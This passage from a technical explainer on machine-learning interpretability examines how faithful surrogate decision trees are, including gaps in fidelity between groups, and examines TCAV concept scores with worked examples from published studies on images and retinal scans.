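Because of the third step, the I-Net can learn how a network's weights reflect the location of its training data. Once trained, the I-Net needs only the weights of the network it is explaining, about 3,200 numbers for the credit network. An outsider auditing a commercial model would usually not have the weights.

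For the credit network, the I-Net's tree predicts "default" if the previous month's payment was at least three months late and "no default" otherwise. Its predictions matched the network's for 75.8% of real test clients. Across all eight datasets, the I-Net's trees averaged 86.2% fidelity, compared with 73.2% for the best of three ways of generating random inputs.

The I-Net's tree matches the credit network on 75.8% of test clients, which is probably only about one percentage point better than always giving the same answer. Several other surrogates scored exactly 74.73%, and others exactly 25.27%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some surrogates always predicted "no default" and others always predicted "default". If so, a surrogate that ignores the client's data matches the network 74.73% of the time, and the I-Net's tree matches it on only 32 more of the 3,000 test clients.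 The same pattern appears in a cervical cancer dataset, where the I-Net's tree scored 84.71% and another surrogate scored 15.29%, so that tree probably does no better than a constant answer.

Marton and colleagues support the I-Net's split with the clients' real outcomes. About 29% of clients with the long delay avoided default, compared with 78% of all clients. This shows that the delay predicts default, but not that the network relies on the delay. The network also may not predict defaults well. An earlier version of the paper, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2022), reports the network's accuracy as 78.3%, while always predicting "no default" would be right for 77.9% of the 30,000 clients.

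### Fidelity for each of the model's answers

A constant surrogate, like the one that approved every loan applicant and had 95% fidelity, is easy to expose by measuring agreement separately for each answer the model gives. Poyiadzi and colleagues do this with true-positive and true-negative rates. For the credit network, the two constant surrogates would score as follows:

| Surrogate's answer | Overall fidelity | Agreement when network predicts "default" | Agreement when network predicts "no default" | Average of the two |
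|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no default" | 75% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always "default" | 25% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The two rates average 50% for both surrogates, which shows that neither distinguishes between clients. The tree fitted to random inputs has almost the same results as those in the second row.

### Fidelity for each group of people

A surrogate's fidelity can be 95% overall but 97% for nine-tenths of people and 77% for the rest. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps on four datasets. They trained a neural network on each, then fitted two global surrogates to it: a small decision tree and an additive model like the one Tan and colleagues fitted to COMPAS. None of the models received the person's race or sex. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower fidelity was for the worst-matched group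 than overall.

| Data | Prediction | Groups compared | Gap for tree | Gap for additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Law students | Passing the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Intensive care patients | Death | Sex | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Criminal defendants | Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The large gaps all come from the law student dataset. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest this may be because it has five groups instead of two, which gives more chances for one of them to fare badly. The gaps were smaller when the surrogates imitated a logistic regression on the same students instead of the neural network, at 3.7 points for the tree and 0.9 for the additive model.

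Local explanations had the same problem. LIME's local linear models had a gap of 21.4 points for the law-school network. SHAP values had no gap, but only because they always add up to the model's output when they include every feature. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a subset of the features, gaps appeared. They also cite work from the same year by Dai and colleagues, who used other measures and found differences in explanation quality between groups.

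The worst-matched group can be the majority. In the census data, the tree's fidelity differed by 3.4 points between men and women, and its fidelity for the worse-matched sex was 1.1 points below the overall figure. With two groups, this shortfall equals the gap between them multiplied by the better-matched group's share of the data. The better-matched group was therefore about a third of the data, so the tree matched the larger group less well.

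A gap can also look small because of how one measures fidelity. For intensive care patients, a tree imitating a logistic regression had a fidelity gap of only 1.2 points between men and women. The regression predicted death for about 4% of patients, so the tree could match most of its answers by predicting survival for everyone. Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how well the tree ranked patients the regression predicted would die above those it predicted would survive. By that measure, the gap was 8.1 points.

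#### Equal fidelity can still hide unequal treatment

People often examine a surrogate to find out whether the original model treats groups differently. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap in approval rates between two groups differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors in those groups. An error counts as +1 when the surrogate approves someone the model refuses, and −1 when it refuses someone the model approves.

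Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and a surrogate has 95% fidelity for each group, meaning it matches the model's decision for 95% of applicants. If the surrogate refuses applicants in every group A mismatch and approves them in every group B mismatch, it approves 55% of both groups, and the model's 10-point gap in approval rates disappears. An analyst studying fairness therefore needs to know the direction of the surrogate's errors as well as their number.

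In the law-school data, the tree's estimate of the difference in predicted pass rates between pairs of racial groups was off by an average of 4.9 points. The network's own difference was 13.7 points.

#### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues trained the tree on equal numbers of examples from each group, but this did not reliably reduce the gaps. Training a fairer law-school network reduced the average difference in the tree's fidelity between racial groups from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the difference in how well the tree ranked students did not shrink (5.8 points before and 7.0 after).

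They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and an explanation of it. Larger fidelity gaps between the sexes led to less accurate decisions for the sex where the explanation matched the model less closely. They estimate that this could lead to wrong decisions on over 200 of 60,000 yearly law school applications. The estimate is speculative because the simulation's figures for how explanations influence people come from a different task.

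### How large a faithful tree has to be

The gaps would vanish if the surrogate matched the model on every input, but a readable surrogate may be too small for that. Suppose incomes and debts are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and a bank's model approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with steps. For example, it can divide incomes into n equal bands and, in each band, approve applicants whose debt is below the band's midpoint. This tree has 2n leaves and disagrees with the model on 1/(4n) of applicants.

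| Income bands | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 95% |
| 25 | 50 | 99% |
| 250 | 500 | 99.9% |

These figures hold only for evenly spread applicants. If each applicant's income were within a few dollars of their debt, and higher than it for half of them, the ten-leaf tree would match the model on about 50% of applicants. More bands would help, but the tree needs more of them as incomes and debts get closer.

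Bressan and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* that any yes-or-no model, paired with any set of simple tests for building a tree, falls into one of three cases. They measure a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of tests on any path.

- **Some inputs put a limit on fidelity.** However deep the tree, it cannot get arbitrarily close to the model. This happens if the model uses a feature that the tests leave out, as the surrogates for COMPAS probably did.
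- **Fidelity can be as high as one likes, but no depth is always enough.** For any set of inputs, some tree is close enough, but a different set may require a much deeper one. The model that compares income with debt is an example.
- **One fixed depth is always enough.** It works for all inputs and any required fidelity. A tree of depth two, for instance, always reproduces the sign of x₁·x₂.

The theorem shows that if there is a limit on the required depth that depends only on the required fidelity, whatever the inputs, then one fixed depth is enough for every level of fidelity. For models with no such limit, a small tree's high fidelity on one population does not guarantee high fidelity on another.

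#### Exact copies of a forest

A fixed depth can still mean an enormous tree. Consider a forest of nine trees that each test a different yes-or-no feature, with a majority vote deciding the output. The forest has only 18 leaves in total. A single tree that reproduces it has to keep testing features until five answers agree, which takes 252 leaves. Testing the features in another order would not help, because they all count equally. A smaller tree could test only some of them and follow the majority among those. If yes and no are equally likely for every feature, its fidelity would be:

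| Features tested | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 71% |
| 5 | 20 | 79% |
| 7 | 70 | 86% |
| 9 | 252 | 100% |

With 21 features instead of nine, the exact tree has 705,432 leaves.

Vidal and Schiffer's exact algorithm for born-again trees, published in 2020, could not make that tree any smaller. Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers for one common class of optimisation problems have become 1,000 to 1,000,000 times faster since the early 2000s. Faster solvers can help find the smallest exact surrogate, but they cannot make it smaller or easier to read.

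### Linear models in the leaves

A tree can be much smaller if each leaf contains a simple formula instead of a single answer. For example, once a tree for x₁·x₂ splits on x₁, a linear model fits each side exactly. The greedy search that failed with single-answer leaves therefore succeeds with its first split.

In their 2023 study of surrogate trees, Herbinger and colleagues compared four algorithms of this kind on simulated data. One test used the formula

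y = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃

with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single linear model can explain about 85% of the variation in this formula, because it misses the last term. Splitting at x₃ = 0 should raise that to about 96%, since each half can then have its own coefficient for x₂. The measured results were close to this. Herbinger and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on the simulated data and fitted surrogates to it. Surrogates with about two leaves reached an R² of 0.963 on unseen inputs, and those with about 14 leaves reached 0.991.

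The improvement from 0.963 to 0.991 makes the surrogate harder to interpret. With three features, each leaf has four numbers to read, so 14 leaves have 56. With the credit network's 23 features, each leaf could have 24. For smooth interactions like this one, Herbinger and colleagues suggest also trying additive models with terms for pairs of features.

The trees did better when effects changed abruptly. In another simulation, the effect of one feature depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether a third feature was above its average, creating four regions, each with a linear formula. SLIM and GUIDE found trees with exactly four leaves in every run at one setting. The other two algorithms, MOB and CTree, tended to split on the wrong feature and produced larger trees with lower fidelity. So even when a small, accurate surrogate exists, whether an analyst finds it can depend on the algorithm.

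All of these results come from simulations with a few features, so they do not show how many leaves a surrogate tree would need for a network like the credit-default one.

### Keeping a few local models

*ExplainReduce* (2025) starts instead with a large collection of local models, each of which approximates the original model around one input. It then selects a small subset that together approximate the original model well. Finding the best subset is an optimisation problem, which the method solves approximately by choosing models greedily.

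For the product x₁·x₂, two local linear models are enough to cover all four inputs. Close to (+1, +1), the best linear approximation is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It also gives the right output at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), but at (−1, −1) it gives −3 instead of 1. The approximation around (−1, −1) is −x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is right there and at the same two mixed inputs. Averaging the local models for all four inputs would give 0 everywhere, because their coefficients cancel.

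Selecting models avoids the cancellation, but a reader still has to know which model applies to a new input. Choosing by the output alone can mislead. At (+1, −1), both local models correctly output −1, but one has positive coefficients for x₁ and x₂ and the other has negative ones. Raising x₁ there lowers the product and raising x₂ increases it, so each model has the wrong sign for one feature.

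A decision tree's tests determine which leaf applies to each input. A set of local models could be easier to obtain, since many analysts already have local explanations, but someone has to specify which inputs each model covers.

### Training the network to resemble a tree

The third approach changes the original model. Many different networks can be about equally accurate on the same data, so a developer could look for one that a small tree imitates well. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, do this by training a network to minimise

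prediction error + λ × average path length

The path length is the average number of tests an input passes through in a decision tree fitted to the network's current outputs. If half the inputs reach a leaf after one test and the other half after two, the path length is 1.5. A larger λ puts more weight on a short tree.

Training adjusts a network's weights by following gradients, but path length has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to estimate the path length from the weights, and follow the gradient of that estimate instead. Like the I-Net, this network takes another network's weights as input.

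They tested the method on medical records and speech. One dataset covered 11,786 intensive care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Among networks that could be imitated by short trees, averaging 2 to 10 tests, those trained with the new penalty ranked patients by risk better than those trained with standard penalties. They scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong penalty, the trees were also fairly stable. In a simulated task, 7 of 10 networks trained from different starting values led to trees with the same structure.

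A specialist in treating sepsis found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital unexpectedly predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it, so the researchers suspected that the records lacked important variables.

The trees still disagreed with their networks fairly often, with fidelity ranging from 81% for deaths in hospital to 93% for several other outcomes. The penalty counts tests, not mismatches, so it favours networks with short trees even if those trees are imperfect copies. The published figures are also overall percentages, so they could be high for rare outcomes even if the tree missed most of the network's positive predictions.

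#### One tree for each region

A strong penalty can also make the network itself too simple. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that people don't expect one rule to cover every situation. Doctors, for example, may treat patients differently after surgery. The researchers therefore divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise and fit a separate tree in each.

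Adding up the path lengths of all the trees turned out to be a poor penalty. The network could reduce the total by giving the same answer throughout an easy region while remaining complicated in a hard one. Penalising mainly the regions with the longest paths worked better. On an artificial task with five regions, the results were:

| Training method | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
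| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region, longest paths penalised | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The penalty improved accuracy here because the training data were few and noisy, and the unrestricted network had fitted the noise.

Across six real datasets, the regional trees matched their networks on 88% to 91% of inputs. The researchers argue that perfect fidelity would be undesirable, because the network should be able to use more complicated patterns for difficult cases. This is a reasonable way to build an accurate model, but it leaves those cases without a correct explanation.

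A hospital could easily address Rudin's objection that users don't know which cases a surrogate gets wrong. It could run both the network and the tree on each patient and flag every disagreement for review. Only someone who can run the network can do this, and changing how the network is trained requires even more control.

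## TCAV on zebras, captioned photographs and retinal scans

Most surrogates need only the original model's outputs. TCAV also needs a network's activations and gradients, but it leaves the network unchanged and can test concepts that nobody labelled in the training data. Kim and colleagues presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2018, with experiments on photographs of everyday objects and scans of the retina.

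### From example images to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes raise a network's score for "zebra". Call an image x, its activations at the chosen layer f(x), and the function that turns those activations into the zebra score h. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a concept set, such as photographs of striped things, and a random set of other photographs. Neither has to come from the training data.
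2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. It looks for weights w and a constant b that make w·a + b positive for the activations a of striped images and negative for those of random images.
4. Divide w by its length. The result is the CAV, v, which has length 1 and points at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, towards the striped side.
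5. For each zebra image, calculate the concept sensitivity S(x), which is the slope of the zebra score along v.
6. Calculate the TCAV score, the share of zebra images with positive sensitivity.

The sensitivity in step 5 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε as ε → 0, which equals ∇h(f(x)) · v

Step 3 produces a direction even if the concept set is a random collection of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random sets, typically 500 times, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. They accept a concept as related to the class only if the test rejects an average score of 0.5. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that the published code instead compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random images. Scores can vary with the random set, the concept images and the layer, and the t-test also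 has weaknesses.

An analyst can check what a CAV represents by sorting images by how closely their activations align with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, possibly because of the suits and ties that executives wear.

### A score for four zebras

Suppose the layer has only two activations, the CAV for "striped" is (1, 0), and the analyst has four zebra images:

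| Image | Gradient of zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.3 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.05, 0.9) | −0.05 | no |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The TCAV score is an average of local results. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) write it as the mean of one number per image, which is 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. Unlike averaging attributions, TCAV uses a direction that a person chooses in advance and counts only the sign of each local result.

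If the sensitivity of image 3 were −5 instead of −0.05, the TCAV score would still be 0.75, although the average sensitivity would fall from 0.36 to −0.88. If it were 0.01, the score would rise to 1, although almost nothing would have changed. The score ignores size, which is easy to forget. In the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Been Kim herself described the score as how much the probability of a prediction increases.

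Schrouff and colleagues point out two reasons to discard the sizes of the sensitivities. They have no known scale, and a steep slope at one point does not show how much the concept contributed. The same slope could belong to a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.92. Kim and colleagues mention that the sizes could be used instead, and *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for concept explanations of language models, uses them.

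Averaging the raw sensitivities brings TCAV even closer to ordinary aggregation, because it gives the same result as averaging the gradients and taking the component along the CAV. The average gradient of the four zebras is (0.3625, 0.175), and its component along the CAV is 0.3625, which is also the average sensitivity. Positive and negative effects can therefore cancel.

### Relative CAVs

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Striped and dotted surfaces, for example, both have stronger textures than most random photographs. A relative CAV removes what two concepts share. It comes from a classifier trained to separate one concept set from the other, rather than from a random set.

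Suppose the average activations are (0, 0) for random images, (3, 4) for striped ones and (0, 4) for dotted ones. A simple way to obtain a CAV, which Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, list as an alternative to training a classifier, is to subtract one average from the other:

| Comparison | Difference | CAV | Sensitivity if the gradient is (−1, 2) |
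|---|---|---|---|
| Striped against random | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Dotted against random | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Striped against dotted | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |

Stripes and dots both raise the class score compared with random images. The relative sensitivity is negative because moving from dots to stripes lowers the score. A low relative score therefore means that the other concept raises the class score more, not that this concept lowers it.

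Reversing the comparison reverses the CAV, so the relative scores of two concepts add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. One concept will therefore look important whenever the other looks unimportant, even if both effects are tiny. With three or more concepts, Kim and colleagues contrasted each one with all the others together, for example comparing stripes with a mixture of dots and meshes. They used relative CAVs for many of their experiments.

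### Stripes, aprons and ping-pong balls

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks that sort photographs into classes. None of the concepts they tested was one of the networks' classes. Many results were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, the most important concept they tried was "arms", which they defined with just 30 pictures from an image search. Earlier researchers had noticed that an image generated to represent a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

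The significance test also removed a misleading result. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

TCAV also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that the score for "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, increasingly so towards the final layers. Kim and colleagues present the ping-pong ball result as quantitative confirmation of an earlier finding. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) had reported that another network often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as ping-pong balls.

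Stock and Cisse studied basketball in more detail. They looked for the images whose classification was hardest to change with tiny alterations, and treated these as the network's typical examples of the class. About 78% of them included a black person, compared with 53% of the training images for basketball. They also found pairs of similar photographs whose main visible difference was skin colour. The network classified those with a black person as basketball and gave the others different labels. These comparisons change the input and observe the output, although two photographs of different people never differ in skin colour alone.

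Schrouff and colleagues later ran TCAV on basketball with a different network, EfficientNet-B3. The ball, jersey, floor and hoop each scored 1, while race scored 0.91 and gender 0.85. They then measured the size of each concept's effect by estimating how much of the change in predicted probability, relative to a reference such as a plain white image, comes from the concept's direction. The ball had the largest effect, followed by the hoop, while the effects of race and gender were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. A concept can therefore have a TCAV score of 0.91 but a very small effect. They caution that their result does not prove the network is unbiased.

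### Captioned photographs with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain which concepts GoogLeNet uses, so agreement with common sense is weak evidence that TCAV works. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test in which they could estimate the right answer. They wrote a caption at the bottom of each photograph in a set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". With 30% noise, a random word replaced three captions in ten.

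Each network could learn to recognise the picture, the caption or both. The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out which. High accuracy meant it had learned to use the picture, and low accuracy meant it depended on the caption. For TCAV, they built image CAVs from each class's pictures and caption CAVs from captions surrounded by scrambled pixels.

The TCAV scores followed the accuracies closely. All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the image concept had a high TCAV score in all of them. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture. Accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept both rose as the captions became noisier.

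The test without captions gives only an approximate answer. A network that can recognise a cab from either the picture or the caption would have perfect accuracy on photographs without captions, even if it also used captions when they were present. Testing it on captions that contradict the picture would reveal this. The accuracies and the TCAV scores also measure different things, so the useful evidence is that they rose and fell together, across only four networks.

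#### Later tests with known answers

Later tests have produced more failures. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a bar was vertical or horizontal. The bars were red or green at random, so colour was irrelevant to the task, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV still found colour significant in two of the three layers. The network was less sensitive to colour than to orientation, but the TCAV score does not reflect that difference. A CAV for colour could be trained because the network's activations still represented colour.

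*Cause and Effect* (2021) repeated the caption idea with dogs and cats, using a network whose training images never combined a dog with the caption "cat". At the network's fifth layer, moving the activations towards that caption still raised the dog score for every image in the test.

Correlations in the images used for the audit can also make CAV-based scores misleading. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on ordinary photographs, then audited it with photographs to which they had added the outline of a microscope lens, mostly on melanomas. The mark never appeared in the training images, yet CAV-based importance scores for it stayed high. Their own method, which accounts for correlations between the concepts and the diagnosis, gave the mark less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers.

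TCAV can also miss the right concept. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 networks, each to detect one of four skin features, such as unusual pigmentation. TCAV passed for 11 of the networks, meaning it ranked the right feature highest, with a significant score, in at least six of eight settings. In one of the network designs, only averaging and a weighted sum follow the last layers, so the gradient there is the same for every image and each run gave a score of exactly 0 or 1. An audit that changed one feature at a time in generated images identified the right feature for all 16 networks, as did a regression of the networks' outputs on measured features. The regression had an easier task than usual, because the researchers had chosen training images in which the features were nearly uncorrelated.

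In all these tests, the researchers knew which concept to try. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly, Been Kim and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted signals such as a blurred background. They concluded that concept activation and the other explanation methods they tried were ineffective when the user did not know what signal to look for.

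### Can people read saliency maps or concept scores?

Kim and colleagues used the captioned photographs to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect one prediction. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person judged one network, trained either with accurate captions or with entirely random ones. In each of six tasks, participants saw four photographs with saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

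People who saw the maps identified the more important concept correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they saw no significant difference between the two concepts or chose the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two map-making methods led people to the right answer, the other did not.

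The study is good evidence that these maps communicate poorly. It does not show that people understand TCAV scores better, because Kim and colleagues compared those scores directly with the estimated right answer instead of showing them to participants.

Schrouff and colleagues did show people concept explanations. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra":

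| Information given | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 69% |
| Concept scores for the class | 65% |
| Concept scores for the class and for each image | 82% |

Scores for the whole class did not help, perhaps partly because the task involved individual images, many of them unusual. One image showed a cross between a zebra and a donkey, and an explanation of what usually matters for zebras is of limited use for predicting how a network will classify it. The scores for each image came from Schrouff and colleagues' size-sensitive measure, not from the original TCAV.

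### A doctor reads the scores for retinal scans

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, caused by diabetes, that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are small bulges in the blood vessels. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a network to assign these grades. They note that doctors often disagree because the signs are so subtle. Kim and colleagues report that the network was correct about 85% of the time. They used TCAV to compare the signs it relied on with the ones doctors use.

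For grade 4, which the network predicted accurately, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with this grade and low for one that they do not. One of the high-scoring signs was scarring from laser treatment. A network that uses such scars is partly detecting that a doctor has already treated severe disease, much as the diabetes forest used minor diagnoses that indicated a recent visit to a doctor.

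For grade 1, the network was less accurate and often predicted grade 2 instead. TCAV gave a fairly high score to HMA, a category of haemorrhages and aneurysms that is more typical of grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight for grade 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix a model's errors.

However, a high TCAV score for HMA in grade 1 means that moving towards HMA raises the grade 1 score, which on its own makes the correct answer more likely. Moving towards HMA could cause the error only if it raised the grade 2 score by more. Suppose a small step towards HMA adds 0.2 to the grade 1 score and 0.6 to the grade 2 score, so that grade 2 gains 0.4 on grade 1. If the developers followed the doctor's suggestion literally and removed the effect on grade 1, grade 2 would gain 0.6 and the error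 would become more common. To explain the error, an analyst would need to measure how sensitive the difference between the two grades' scores is to HMA.

TCAV's results on a different network were also mostly consistent with the medical criteria. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, found that microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1 and new blood vessels for grade 4, as the criteria suggest. For grade 2, the highest-ranked sign was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with grade 3. The researchers found that several grade 2 scans did contain such vessels, and that the network had classified several grade 3 scans as grade 2. For each sign's CAV, they also balanced the other signs between the positive and negative examples, which makes the CAV less likely to represent another sign that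 tends to occur with it.

These studies show how specialists might use TCAV to check their suspicions. In the Quanta interview, Kim said that a doctor who treats this disease was excited by the method because she already had many hypotheses about the network. But neither study changed the network or the scans to see whether the errors went away, so the explanations of those errors are still hypotheses.

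### Does TCAV explain the whole class?

Kim and colleagues argue that TCAV gives global explanations that are "true for each class". A local method may produce contradictory explanations for two images of the same class, whereas TCAV gives one number for the class. They also classify TCAV as a global perturbation method because it shifts every input towards the concept and records the effect.

A single number for the class is convenient, but it doesn't resolve the contradictions between images. In the four-zebra example, the TCAV score of 0.75 is the share of images for which "stripes raise the zebra score" is true, and the statement is false for image 3. The closer the TCAV score is to 0.5, the more the images contradict each other.

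The model x₁·x₂ is the extreme case. Let the concept be a higher x₁, so that the CAV is (1, 0). The derivative of x₁·x₂ along x₁ is x₂, which is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. The table compares this model with two others on the four combinations of +1 and −1:

| Model | Sensitivity to x₁ | TCAV score | Average sensitivity | Average absolute sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
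| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TCAV distinguishes x₁·x₂ from (x₁ + x₂)/2, which the mean absolute SHAP value could not do. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a score near 0.5 as "no consistent effect", which fits x₁·x₂. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes such a score as "minimal influence", which is wrong here because switching x₁ always moves the output from one extreme to the other. The t-test would also reject x₁ as a meaningful concept, since its score does not differ from 0.5.

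TCAV always limits the calculation to one class, but that makes no difference here. If the class contains the inputs with a positive product, its members are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Raising x₁ increases the output for the first and decreases it for the second, so the score is again 0.5.

The bank's loan model can produce the same TCAV score for a different reason, with income as the concept and the two inputs as the layer. A small raise increases Ana's loan score and leaves Ben's unchanged. TCAV counts a sensitivity of zero as not positive, so the TCAV score for these two applicants is 0.5, even though a raise never lowers anyone's loan score.

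A model that ignores x₁ can also have an average score of 0.5 across runs in practice. The exact score for the model x₂ is 0, but a CAV trained on limited examples will usually tilt slightly towards or away from x₂. Every input then has a small positive sensitivity in some runs and a small negative one in others, so the score jumps between 1 and 0. Schrouff and colleagues observed such jumps for irrelevant concepts. For x₁·x₂, a slight tilt changes no signs, and the score stays at 0.5 in every run. An analyst could therefore tell the two models apart by looking at the separate runs, but not from the average alone.

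To find out how x₁ affects x₁·x₂, the analyst would have to split the inputs by x₂ and calculate a score for each group. The score would be 1 where x₂ is +1 and 0 where x₂ is −1. TCAV does not identify this split, so the analyst must already suspect that x₂ matters.

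## Running TCAV again with different random images

A CAV depends on the random photographs that the analyst contrasts with the concept set. A new random set gives a slightly different direction, and sometimes a very different TCAV score. In the four-zebra example, the CAV for "striped" was (1, 0). Suppose a second random set gives (0.995, 0.1), a turn of about 6 degrees:

| Image | Gradient of zebra score | Sensitivity with first CAV | Sensitivity with second CAV |
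|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (−0.05, 0.9) | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The average sensitivity barely changes, from 0.36 to 0.38, but the TCAV score jumps from 0.75 to 1 because image 3's sensitivity becomes positive. This happens once the CAV turns 3.2 degrees in this direction. A class with thousands of images can show the same jump if many of them have sensitivities near zero.

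### How the direction settles

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept images fixed and study what happens as N, the number of random images, grows. They do this because analysts often have few concept images but can easily get as many random ones as they need. A concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples on average.

The variance is easiest to calculate for a CAV that is the difference between the average concept activations and the average random activations. The concept average is the same in every run, so all the variation comes from the random average. If each run uses N independent random images, and V is the variance of one random image's activations summed over the whole layer, the total variance of the CAV is exactly V/N. Quadrupling the number of random images therefore halves the typical error.

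A CAV from a trained classifier has no such simple formula. For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that

√N · (w_N − w_∞) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ

Here w_N is the classifier's weight vector when trained with N random images, and w_∞ is the vector it approaches as N grows. Since the spread of the left side approaches a constant, the spread of w_N falls at a rate of about 1/√N, and its variance falls as 1/N. They derive similar results for support vector machines, the default classifier in the original TCAV software.

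The theorem has four assumptions. One is that the random images surround the concept average, with some beyond it in every direction. The central assumption is that w_N approaches a fixed vector, so the theorem gives the speed of convergence but does not prove that w_N converges. Wenkmann and Garreau checked the assumptions on their data.

An image's concept sensitivity is the sum of the CAV's components weighted by the image's gradient, so the variance of the sensitivity also falls as 1/N.

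### Why the score may keep changing

The TCAV score depends on the sign of each image's sensitivity, which can keep changing between sets of random images even as the sensitivity itself converges. Let μ be the sensitivity an image would have with unlimited random images, and let σ/√N be the standard deviation of its sensitivity across random sets of size N. If the variation is roughly normal, as the theorem implies for large N, the sensitivity is positive for a fraction Φ(√N·μ/σ) of random sets, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

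| μ/σ | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 58% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 98% | 100% |

An image with μ = 0 remains equally likely to have positive or negative sensitivity however many random images the analyst uses. Wenkmann and Garreau argue that such "borderline points" keep the variance of the score from vanishing. Their term also covers images whose sensitivity is only near zero. The signs for those images do settle eventually, as the second row shows, but this may take far more random images than anyone uses.

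Borderline images also tend to flip together, because they share one CAV. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra images are borderline. The TCAV score would have a standard deviation of 0.02 if each flipped independently, but 0.1 if all 20 flipped together.

### Tests on images, tables and text

Wenkmann and Garreau measured both kinds of variation with 10 to 300 random examples. At each size they computed 50 CAVs, and they repeated the whole procedure 10 times. They tested:

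- image classifiers, with concepts such as "striped"
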